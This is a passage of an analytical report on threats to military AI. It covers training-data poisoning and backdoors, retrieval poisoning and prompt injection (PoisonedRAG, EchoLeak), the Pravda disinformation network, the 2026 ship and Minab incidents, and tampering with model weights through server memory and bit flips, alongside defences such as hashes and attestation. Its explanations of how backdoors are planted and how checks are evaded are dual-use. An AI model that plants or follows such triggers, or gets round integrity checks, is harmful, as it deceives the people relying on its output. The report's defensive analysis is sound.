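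The 250-document result covers only gibberish, which is much less dangerous than a plausible false report because a reader would notice it at once. In smaller experiments on more harmful behaviour, Souly and colleagues further trained Meta's finished Llama 3.1 model on poisoned examples that made it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

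The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a finished assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### What the difference costs an attacker

If planting one document in a training set of N documents costs c, an attacker who needs a share p of the data pays p × N × c, while one who needs a fixed number k pays k × c.

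Earlier research had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 per cent of the data. For the largest model in the study, that would be 260 million word fragments, or about 155,000 documents of the size Souly and colleagues used. At $10 each, those documents would cost about $1.55 million, compared with $2,500 for 250 documents. The cost of supplying 0.1 per cent of the data also rises as the developer adds documents, while the cost of supplying 250 stays the same.

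If 500 of the 10,000 pictures in an archive are poisoned, adding 90,000 clean ones would cut the poisoning rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent. This would be a good defence if the attack depends on the share of pictures that are poisoned, but it would do little if 500 poisoned pictures are enough in an archive of any size.

The language-model result doesn't settle whether poisoning an object detector takes a fixed number of images or a fixed share of the training data. Liezenga and colleagues changed the share of poisoned images within one small collection, so the number and the share rose together. Even 40 per cent of their collection is only 582 images. Souly and colleagues produced a precise backdoor with a few hundred poisoned examples, but similar numbers gave Liezenga and colleagues mostly general errors. An attacker therefore can't assume that 250 images would be enough. In Ukraine's archive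 of 5 million frames, 250 frames are 0.005 per cent of the total, while a 30 per cent poisoning rate would require 1.5 million.

Anthropic argues that attackers often have more trouble getting any poisoned material into the training data than producing enough of it. This seems even more true of military archives, most of which outsiders can't reach through a website.

### Where an outsider could reach military data

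Public pictures are probably the easiest way to poison a detector's training data. Liezenga and colleagues note that military developers are following civilian ones in using open collections and pretrained models, because building everything themselves would be extremely slow or sometimes impossible. Checking every picture in a large collection by hand is impractical. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, that an attacker may only need to put corrupted material where developers will later collect it, without breaking into a classified system.

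Two methods exploit how developers collect public data. Some image collections are lists of web addresses for pictures hosted on other people's sites. If a site's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the picture, so the developer downloads something different from what the list's makers saw. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* calls this split-view poisoning. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a source such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy is made, so the false version enters the collection even if an editor soon corrects the page.

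Poisoned data could also come from labelling contractors. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the outside firms that supply data for a model's later training. If 20 people share the labelling equally, one dishonest worker handles 5 per cent of the pictures, so poisoning 30 per cent would take six. A labeller may not be able to add a pattern to a picture, but could use something already in it as the trigger, for example by mislabelling only vehicles with a certain kind of tarpaulin. Dunnett and colleagues cite experiments in which a T-shirt and a basketball served as triggers.

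Equipment captured by the enemy might give it a working login or a copy of the model. The enemy could also leave doctored recordings in its own drones for an army to capture and use as training footage. This second method is speculative, and it depends on the army skipping its own checks.

If a detector is retrained on battlefield footage, the enemy can influence it without access to the system, because the enemy controls what appears in front of the camera. For example, an army could paint the same pattern on its supply lorries for months. The other side's drones would film them, staff would correctly label them as lorries, and the next version of the detector may learn to associate the pattern with lorries. The army could then paint the pattern on its launchers so that the detector mistakes them for lorries. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, since they are all correct. But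 the attack works only if the pattern appears often enough in the training data, the owner retrains the detector at the right time, and the pattern affects the detector's output more than the launcher's shape does. In the meantime, the pattern would also make the army's lorries easier to locate.

Liezenga and colleagues report no confirmed wartime poisoning of a military model, and none of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves one. Those cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users pushed into offensive behaviour in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection; a Russian-linked network that spreads false material online, which models may also retrieve after training; and a study of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. On this evidence, researchers have shown that a military detector can be poisoned only in a test, though a victim might mistake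 a real case for ordinary error.

### What the allied guidance can prevent

In May 2025 the NSA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which recommends getting data from reliable sources, controlling who can change it, and keeping records that make tampering visible.

One measure is to store a hash of each file, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. This works well against split-view poisoning if the list's makers recorded the hashes when they first saw the pictures. It doesn't help against frontrunning, because the false edit is already there when the collector computes the hash.

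The agencies also want people to sign their changes digitally, but a dishonest labeller can still sign a false label, and a thief can use a stolen key. Signatures, like the audit logs missing from the NGC2 prototype, are more useful once investigators have found one bad label and want to trace the rest.

To track provenance, or where data came from, the agencies recommend a signed ledger that users can add entries to but can't erase them from. A developer who discovers that one website supplied false pictures could use the ledger to find every model trained on them. But the ledger wouldn't reveal a problem with footage of those painted lorries, because the footage would have come from the army's own drone and been stored in its own archive. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, secure records attached to media files, which help to establish a picture's origin but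 can't establish that it is true.

Developers should also check data before accepting it and ask suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised material. This assurance is fairly weak, because a supplier that hasn't found the poison can honestly give it. Hershkovitz warns that screening struggles with samples designed to look valid, and that checking finished models is expensive and can miss small distortions. AutoDetect also struggles to detect such samples when their triggers are small.

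Finally, the agencies call for testing a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. Such testing would probably have caught the damage in the Dutch experiment, where accuracy on clean images fell sharply. It wouldn't catch a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact, unless the testers happened to use the trigger. Repeated testing also slows the quick retraining that armies want when an enemy changes its camouflage.

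Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence is reliable, and that organisations should assume some poisoning will succeed and plan how to work when they no longer trust a model. For a targeting team, that could mean keeping an older model and enough trained analysts to check its detections.

### A proposal to poison adversaries' data

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, including in peacetime. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appears on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute and gives his own views, not US policy. He would treat the operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

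Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the adversary's AI would be the most effective method, though he calls it the hardest and riskiest option. The technical research supports him on effectiveness, since Dunnett and colleagues got their most consistent results by controlling training. But if poisoning works best with an insider, his description of it as "relatively low-cost" is less convincing, because recruiting and protecting an agent inside a military laboratory is expensive and dangerous.

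He also sees an opportunity in the number of Chinese AI researchers who study in the United States. But he notes that more than 90 per cent of those who take doctorates there stay after graduating, so most of them wouldn't be in a position to corrupt China's military models.

Conti raises several objections himself. China and Russia are developing defences. They may also poison training data used by the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a damaged system that still destroys things, and could blame Washington if the system killed civilians. He accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but thinks the need to protect American troops justifies it.

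The risk to civilians deserves more weight than Conti gives it. He wants planners to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Liezenga and colleagues failed to get that kind of control even though they chose the data, the labels and the detector. Their mislabelling also caused errors on clean images, and in a real targeting system similar errors could lead a drone to treat a civilian lorry as a military one. An American agency would have much less information about the enemy's model and no reliable way to withdraw the false data once the enemy had trained on it. If it poisoned a public image collection, American and allied developers might download the same pictures.

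## False information in decision-support systems

An attacker can cause a language model to give a wrong answer without poisoning the model itself, by planting a false document in the sources it searches. Armed forces increasingly use language models to search and summarise reports. Two American failures in 2026 show how errors can pass through such work into military operations. An AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and American missiles hit an Iranian school that a database still listed as a military building. Nobody has publicly identified an attacker behind either failure.

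### How a language model answers from documents

A language model's weights hold only what it learned in training, so it needs documents to answer a question about this morning. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages.
2. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors.
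3. When a user asks a question, the software turns that into a vector q and compares it with the vector d of each passage. A common measure is q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way.
4. The software copies the closest passages, perhaps five, into the model's input next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer from that text.

The comparison in step 3 measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true. Suppose an officer asks whether a certain bridge can carry tanks. An engineer's report that discusses several bridges might score 0.70, while a planted web post that repeats the question and answers it falsely scores 0.95. Five such posts could fill all five places and keep the engineer's report from reaching the model.

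Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this attack in *PoisonedRAG*. By planting five texts per question in a collection of millions, they got models to give the false answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. Each text had one part that made the search select it, for which a copy of the question was enough, and another that led the model to the false answer. A real attacker wouldn't know the questions in advance, as the researchers did, but could easily guess that an officer will ask about a particular bridge. The attacker would also have to get the texts into the collection. Anyone can add texts to the open web, but adding them to a secret archive would require a stolen account or a planted document that staff file themselves.

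Planted texts do not change the model's weights, so deleting the texts restores the right answer. This is much easier than repairing a model poisoned during training, but someone has to find the texts first, and any report that already repeats the false answer stays wrong.

### False documents and hidden instructions

The same file can contain both false information and a prompt injection, which affect a model differently. If a captured file states that a convoy is carrying medical supplies when it is carrying shells, the model treats the statement as information and repeats it. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction hidden in the file, such as one to leave the convoy out of every summary.

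A false statement about a convoy affects only answers about that convoy, while a hidden instruction (a prompt injection) could affect anything the model is able to do. This matters more when the model can open files or send messages. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. One e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak data from the user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. No public report describes a successful prompt injection against a military system.

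Software can sometimes catch a prompt injection because a command to an AI system looks odd in a document such as a cargo list. A false report about a convoy is harder to filter out because it looks like any other report, and a filter would need accurate information about the convoy to reject it. Armies planted false papers on each other long before computers, but now a model may read them first, as plain text, and miss signs of forgery such as a wrong stamp.

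### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to fill the internet with such material is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites that republish claims from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the group suggested that their purpose might be to influence AI models, which it called "LLM grooming".

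NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots the following month. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, raising each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of the 450 answers. They linked to the network's articles in 56 answers, or 12 per cent.

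Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They attributed most of these references to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little. A search on such a subject may find a Pravda article because almost nothing else matches.

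The two tests differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they cited the network. The chatbots NewsGuard tested gave about 150 answers containing false claims, at most 56 of which linked to a Pravda site. Many of the rest may have drawn on other sources of the same claims. The wording of questions also affects the results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, found in October 2025 that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a quarter of answers to malicious questions but only about a tenth of answers to neutral ones. NewsGuard's 33 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, which gives it an interest in the problem. All three tests used chatbots that their makers have since updated or replaced.

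The data-void explanation is less reassuring for an army than for the public. Intelligence officers often ask about places that reliable outlets may not have covered, such as a minor road, a small port or a village that changed hands yesterday. A few planted articles could then make up most of the search results.

No public evidence shows that Pravda material has reached a military decision-support system or influenced a military decision. Such material could plausibly reach one, though, because military staff use chatbots widely. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform and written tens of millions of prompts within five months. In the Chinese ship case, a chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intelligence.

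### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

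Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account in more detail. The information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot to examine the intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as regular intelligence.

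One source said the report "almost started a war". Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first, because it removed a reason to doubt the answer without adding any evidence for it. An officer who sees an answer in a chatbot's window knows a chatbot produced it, but the same answer in a standard report looks as though an analyst has already assessed it.

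Business Today calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot invented a detail. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot may instead have misread a real item, such as a part with both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst can catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but catching a misreading requires knowing what the part is for.

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil as a possibility. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, so the story depends on anonymous sources. Officials familiar with the military's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking the systems' output.

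Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone planted the error. But a state that wanted a clash between the United States and China could try for the same result by publishing a false cargo list or shipping notice. This would work only if the chatbot found the page and no secret intelligence clearly contradicted it.

### The warning that never reached the target list

On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Correct information had not reached the people who needed it. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

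The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. By 2019, an analyst had noticed changes and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

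The old classification stayed in that database. Officers at Central Command later created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). Staff loaded the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database either. This may have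 been the analyst's warning or a second one.

Outdated imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, two years after the walls went up, and a careful look might have revealed the school. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or the reviewers didn't know what had been there before. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* favours the second explanation. Without earlier images for comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

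### Whether Maven was at fault

Officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

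These accounts are more consistent than they first appear. No public evidence shows that a model misidentified the school as a barracks. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier, and nobody had updated the entry after the building became a school. Maven processed the entry quickly for staff who thought the software checked more than it did. Palantir's contract may define its responsibilities clearly, but that doesn't help if the officers using the software understand them differently.

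After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests a useful check was technically possible, although nobody has published how many errors the functions catch or miss.

U.S. officials have explained very little. In March, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly told NPR that the investigation was continuing and that "the United States does not target civilians" (Michigan Public, 2026). Asked about its databases, the Defense Intelligence Agency said its analysts' work was thorough. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on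 their report.

Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold it back at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said it had no updates to announce. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completion. However, the 30 days don't begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is still open.

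### Counting one source twice

Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, but reviews that all start from the same database entry only repeat one piece of evidence. A decision-support system that combines reports can likewise treat several from the same source as independent confirmation.

Suppose a headquarters thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain wood hides a rocket launcher. The odds are 1 to 99. A report changes them according to this rule:

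new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if a launcher is there ÷ chance of the report if none is there)

If observers report a launcher in 50 per cent of woods that hide one and in 5 per cent of woods that don't, each independent report multiplies the odds that a wood hides a launcher by ten. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a/(a + b).

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
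| No report | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 10 to 99 | 9.2% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 99 | 50.3% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 to 99 | 91.0% |
| Two reports from one source | 10 to 99 | 9.2% |

In the last row, the second report repeats the first. It would have arrived whether or not the launcher was there, so it multiplies the odds by one. Software that treats the two reports as independent shows 50.3 per cent instead of the correct 9.2 per cent. With five copies, it would show 99.9 per cent. If the headquarters also knew that the enemy had planted the original, it would have no reason to multiply the odds by ten at all, and the estimate would return to about 1 per cent.

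Even a modest suspicion of copying should change the result a lot. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the second report is a copy. The chance of receiving it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the launcher is there, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it isn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds that the launcher is there by 2.5 instead of ten, and the probability rises to only 20 per cent.

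Copies are easy to mistake for independent reports. A Telegram post can appear on dozens of Pravda sites, and an analyst may cite one site while a chatbot summarises another. Headquarters then receives an intelligence note and an AI summary that may share hardly a sentence, even though both come from the same post. In the ship case, the chatbot's answer and the formatted report were two forms of a single source.

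### Tracing sources and separating open data

The direct remedy for double counting is to tag every claim with an identifier for its original source. Software can then group claims with the same origin and let each group change the odds only once. This works well when reports keep their references, but it fails if an analyst pastes in a chatbot's answer without them or if the chatbot cites a passage that doesn't support what it wrote.

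Secrecy also makes sources harder to trace, because intelligence agencies hide their informants' identities even from each other. Two agencies may therefore quote the same person without knowing it. They could share a code for each source instead of a name, but the codes might help a spy work out who the informant is. Source tracing also fails to detect when one enemy officer has written posts under five names, because each post has a different address.

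A second defence is to keep trusted data apart from material that anyone could have written. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the outside documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and controls where each piece of data may go, so a hidden instruction in a document can't add a step such as sending a file to a stranger. This is a good defence against unauthorised actions, but it doesn't protect against false information such as a fake cargo list, because the second model will extract the false entries as written.

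For false documents, separation mainly means keeping information labeled with its source. A report that combines a web page with an intercepted message should show which source each sentence came from. If the claim about nuclear components depended on a web page, an officer should be able to see that before launching aircraft. The public accounts don't establish which of the ship report's sources led to the error.

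Complete separation would be a mistake. At Minab, the warning about the school was already cut off from the targeting database, and a search of public information could have helped. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. An enemy could exploit this by marking a missile depot as a school on a public map.

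A sensible compromise is to let publicly available information delay a strike but not authorise one. A false school on a map would then delay an army while someone checked a recent image. The enemy could add hundreds of false schools to slow the work, and planners should expect this harassment. Such delays are still far better than attacking a school because a map falsely labels it a depot.

### Human checks under time pressure

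People have the last chance to catch an error. In the ship case, they caught it only after aircraft were in the air, and the public accounts don't explain what made them look. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

Before the Minab strike, planners had less time and fewer staff. According to Bloomberg's sources, work on target lists that had taken hours in past wars took several minutes with Maven. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have found the school.

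Semafor reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Working for 48 hours without a break, one person would have had less than three minutes per target, and ten people dividing the list would have had about 29 minutes per target. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of targets they had already checked in earlier weeks is public.

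Small error rates produce many mistakes at this scale. If 1 per cent of database entries are out of date in a way that matters, a list of 1,000 targets contains ten wrong ones, and reviewers who catch 90 per cent of these would miss one. At that rate, the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon counted in 38 days would include 13 uncaught errors.

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they also see new evidence. A reviewer with the same classification and the same old image as earlier reviewers can confirm that the entry is consistent, but not that it is true. A recent image is better evidence, and so is the date when someone last verified the building's use. Target vetting, a formal check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether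 Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI-assisted targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Software could save reviewers time by flagging the most doubtful targets. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 and each took 30 minutes to examine, ten people could finish in five hours, compared with 50 hours for the full list. The other 900 would get less attention, so an enemy who knew how the software chose which targets to flag would try to keep false entries among them. Checking a random sample of the 900 would give commanders a rough estimate of how many errors the software missed.

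## Tampering with a model's weights and hardware

Tracing every claim to its source offers little protection if someone has changed the model that reads the sources. In October 2026 Eclypsium, an American hardware security company, showed how an attacker could do this without touching the model's files. Its researchers altered some of a model's weights in a server's memory, and the model then gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. This was a test, and nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a military model.

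### The Taiwan demonstration

Lyngaas (2026) reported the research for CNN on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In another test, a model on the altered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The full CNN story on Scripps News describes the increase in the Taiwan probability as vast but gives no figures, so it could mean a rise from 2 to 20 per cent or from 10 to 90.

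The attack used small computers that sit alongside a server's main processors, including the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely, and the data processing unit, which handles network traffic. An attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches one of them, and certain protections have to be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory from the data processing unit. The researchers said this takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. That time apparently covers only the change itself, and breaking into the network could take far longer.

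A data processing unit can use direct memory access to reach memory without going through the main processors. This saves time, but security software on the main processors may miss what the unit writes. In Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) likewise writes that the compromise is outside the view of traditional security controls. Two of the company's researchers, Lyakhov and Michael, had already shown part of the method in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*. They got past the start-up check on an Nvidia data processing unit, installed malware that runs as the unit starts, and attacked the server's memory from there.

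Hackers have also exploited management controllers outside the laboratory. In June 2025 the American agency CISA added a flaw in one maker's controller software to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The flaw let a remote attacker skip the login. This kind of break-in is therefore realistic where operators leave the controllers reachable over a network, though there is no public sign that any intruder has then changed a model's weights.

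Nvidia, which had worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, called the scenarios hypothetical and said it had found nothing "the industry wasn't previously aware of". Its spokesperson added that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well such protections work depends on how operators configure and use them. The two companies hardly disagree about the method. The practical risk depends on how many operators leave the protections off, and CNN's story has no figure for that.

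Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a product that checks firmware. The product compares firmware with a database of 15 million known good versions, according to Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the chipmaker. Two outside hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible, though CNN doesn't report that either of them repeated the test. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct-memory-access attacks, which supports Nvidia's point that the technique is old.

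Nvidia had announced a security platform for AI agents the month before. The Associated Press's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes software that limits what an agent may do and a separate on-chip layer that intervenes if the agent exceeds those limits. Neither would do much about the Taiwan answer, because a model that gives a wrong probability hasn't exceeded its permissions. CNN says the platform also guards against hardware attacks.

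An attacker may not need the small computers, because Eclypsium considers the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target, according to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could make a model write insecure code, for example by weakening the check that a program has reached a genuine server. That could matter to the US Army, where a soldier at the Ivy Mass exercise used AI coding tools to write a program.

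### Why a few weights can change one answer

A language model turns a question into a long list of internal numbers, then uses them to compute a score for each possible answer. Each score is a weighted sum. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the difference between the scores gives the odds:

odds of yes = e^(score for yes − score for no)

Suppose a model puts the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 5 per cent. One of its internal numbers is 5 when a question concerns Taiwan and 0.01 when it doesn't. An attacker raises the weight that connects this number to "yes" by 0.8. The score for "yes" then rises by 5 × 0.8 = 4, which multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55, and raises the probability to 74 per cent. On a question about something else, the score rises by only 0.008, which would raise a probability of 5 per cent to 5.04 per cent.

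A real model represents each subject with many internal numbers and uses each number for many subjects. An attacker may therefore have to change several weights and accept some side effects on other questions, perhaps those about Chinese naval exercises. Choosing the weights also takes detailed knowledge of the model, which is easiest to get from a copy.

*Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip* describes OneFlip, an attack in which researchers backdoored a classifier by flipping one bit of one weight in its final layer. The backdoor does not lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker needs access to the model's weights in advance.

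### Flipping bits in graphics memory

An attacker can also change weights by physically disturbing the memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge, and a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can disturb the neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers at the University of Toronto used this attack, which they called GPUHammer, on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a graphics processor common in heavy computing. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, they flipped eight bits and a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from 80 per cent to roughly 1 per cent.

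Flipping a single bit in a weight's exponent, the part of the stored number that sets its scale, can cause a massive loss of accuracy, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which far outweighs everything else in the weighted sum.

An operator would soon notice a model that is nearly always wrong, so this result is closer to sabotage than to deception. The attacker's program also has to run on the same graphics processor as the model, which is plausible in a cloud that shares processors among customers but less so on a dedicated military server. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, can repair a single flipped bit. But it wouldn't stop an attack like Eclypsium's, because the memory system computes new check bits for whatever a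 device writes.

### What a hash proves

Suppose a developer finishes a detection model on Monday and computes its hash with SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 256-bit number. On Wednesday a drone unit downloads the file, computes the hash again and gets the same number. The chance that a different file would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77, so the unit can be sure it has the file the developer hashed. If someone had changed one weight from 0.50 to 0.51 on Tuesday, the two hashes would have differed.

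A file can match the developer's hash and still be unsafe, because a dishonest labeller may have planted a backdoor through the training data before the developer computed the hash.

The unit also needs the correct hash to compare against, and an intruder who controls the download site can replace both the file and the hash beside it. Digital signatures guard against this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and the unit checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can't sign a replacement without stealing the private key. But the signature will still be valid if the developer unknowingly signs a model with a backdoor.

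A hash check also covers only the file on the disk, at the moment of the check. If a server checks and loads the file at 06:00 and an attacker changes a weight in memory at 06:05, another check at 06:10 still succeeds because the file hasn't changed. Restarting the server then reloads the original weights and erases the evidence of the change.

The operator could hash the weights in memory every few minutes to detect tampering, but an attacker could restore the original weight before each check, and a checking program on a compromised server isn't reliable anyway. It would probably be safer to send each question to a second server, run by different staff, and compare the answers. This doubles the computation. Comparing only a sample of questions takes less, but a change that affects only answers about Taiwan will go unnoticed unless the sample includes a question about Taiwan.

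### From the developer to the drone

A military detector may go through several versions before it reaches a drone, and one hash can't cover them all.

The developer may start with a downloaded public model. A signature would reveal whether someone swapped the file after publication, but not whether the publisher uploaded a malicious file in the first place. Smith and Ingram report that models with hidden code were still appearing on Hugging Face in early 2025. Keras, a toolkit for building models, has a safe mode meant to block such code, but an attacker can bypass it with a model file in an older format. Smith and Ingram advise developers to test downloaded models on an isolated machine, where hidden code can do less harm.

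Engineers then convert the model for the drone's small processor. They often quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely, for example as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. They may also remove weights that contribute little. These steps change the file's hash, so comparing it with the original hash can't reveal whether someone also altered the model or substituted another file during conversion.

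Conversion can also activate a hidden behaviour. Suppose a hundred weights of 0.04 each multiply an input of 1, adding 4 to a score. If the conversion rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, they all become zero and add nothing to the score. Smith and Ingram cite research in which such rounding effects served as triggers. Tests of the original model wouldn't reveal the problem, so an army has to test the converted one. If the conversion gives identical output every time, a second team could also repeat it on another machine and compare the hashes, which would expose a substituted file.

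After the tests, an approving office signs the converted file and an update server sends it out. If the office keeps its private key off that server, an intruder on the server can replace the file but can't sign the replacement, so the drone's software should reject it. The software also has to check the version number. Otherwise, an intruder could send an older signed model with a known weakness.

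The drone's software makes a final check when it loads the model. That check is only as trustworthy as the software itself, and Lyakhov and Michael's work on the Nvidia unit shows that attackers can sometimes get past start-up checks.

Attestation extends these checks to the machine. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that the maker endorses each device's identity before shipping, the device produces signed claims about its state, and another computer compares those claims with a policy. A headquarters could then refuse to send a model to a server with unapproved firmware. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) recommends protected areas inside processors to shield models and data in use, with attestation to prove that they remain unaltered. Bursell heads an industry consortium that promotes the technology.

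These protections could make tampering with memory much harder, but they can have flaws. Researchers at ETH Zurich found one in AMD server processors that could let a malicious cloud provider read encrypted memory and forge attestations, according to The New Indian Express article *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk*. AMD has issued patches.

### When the enemy has the device

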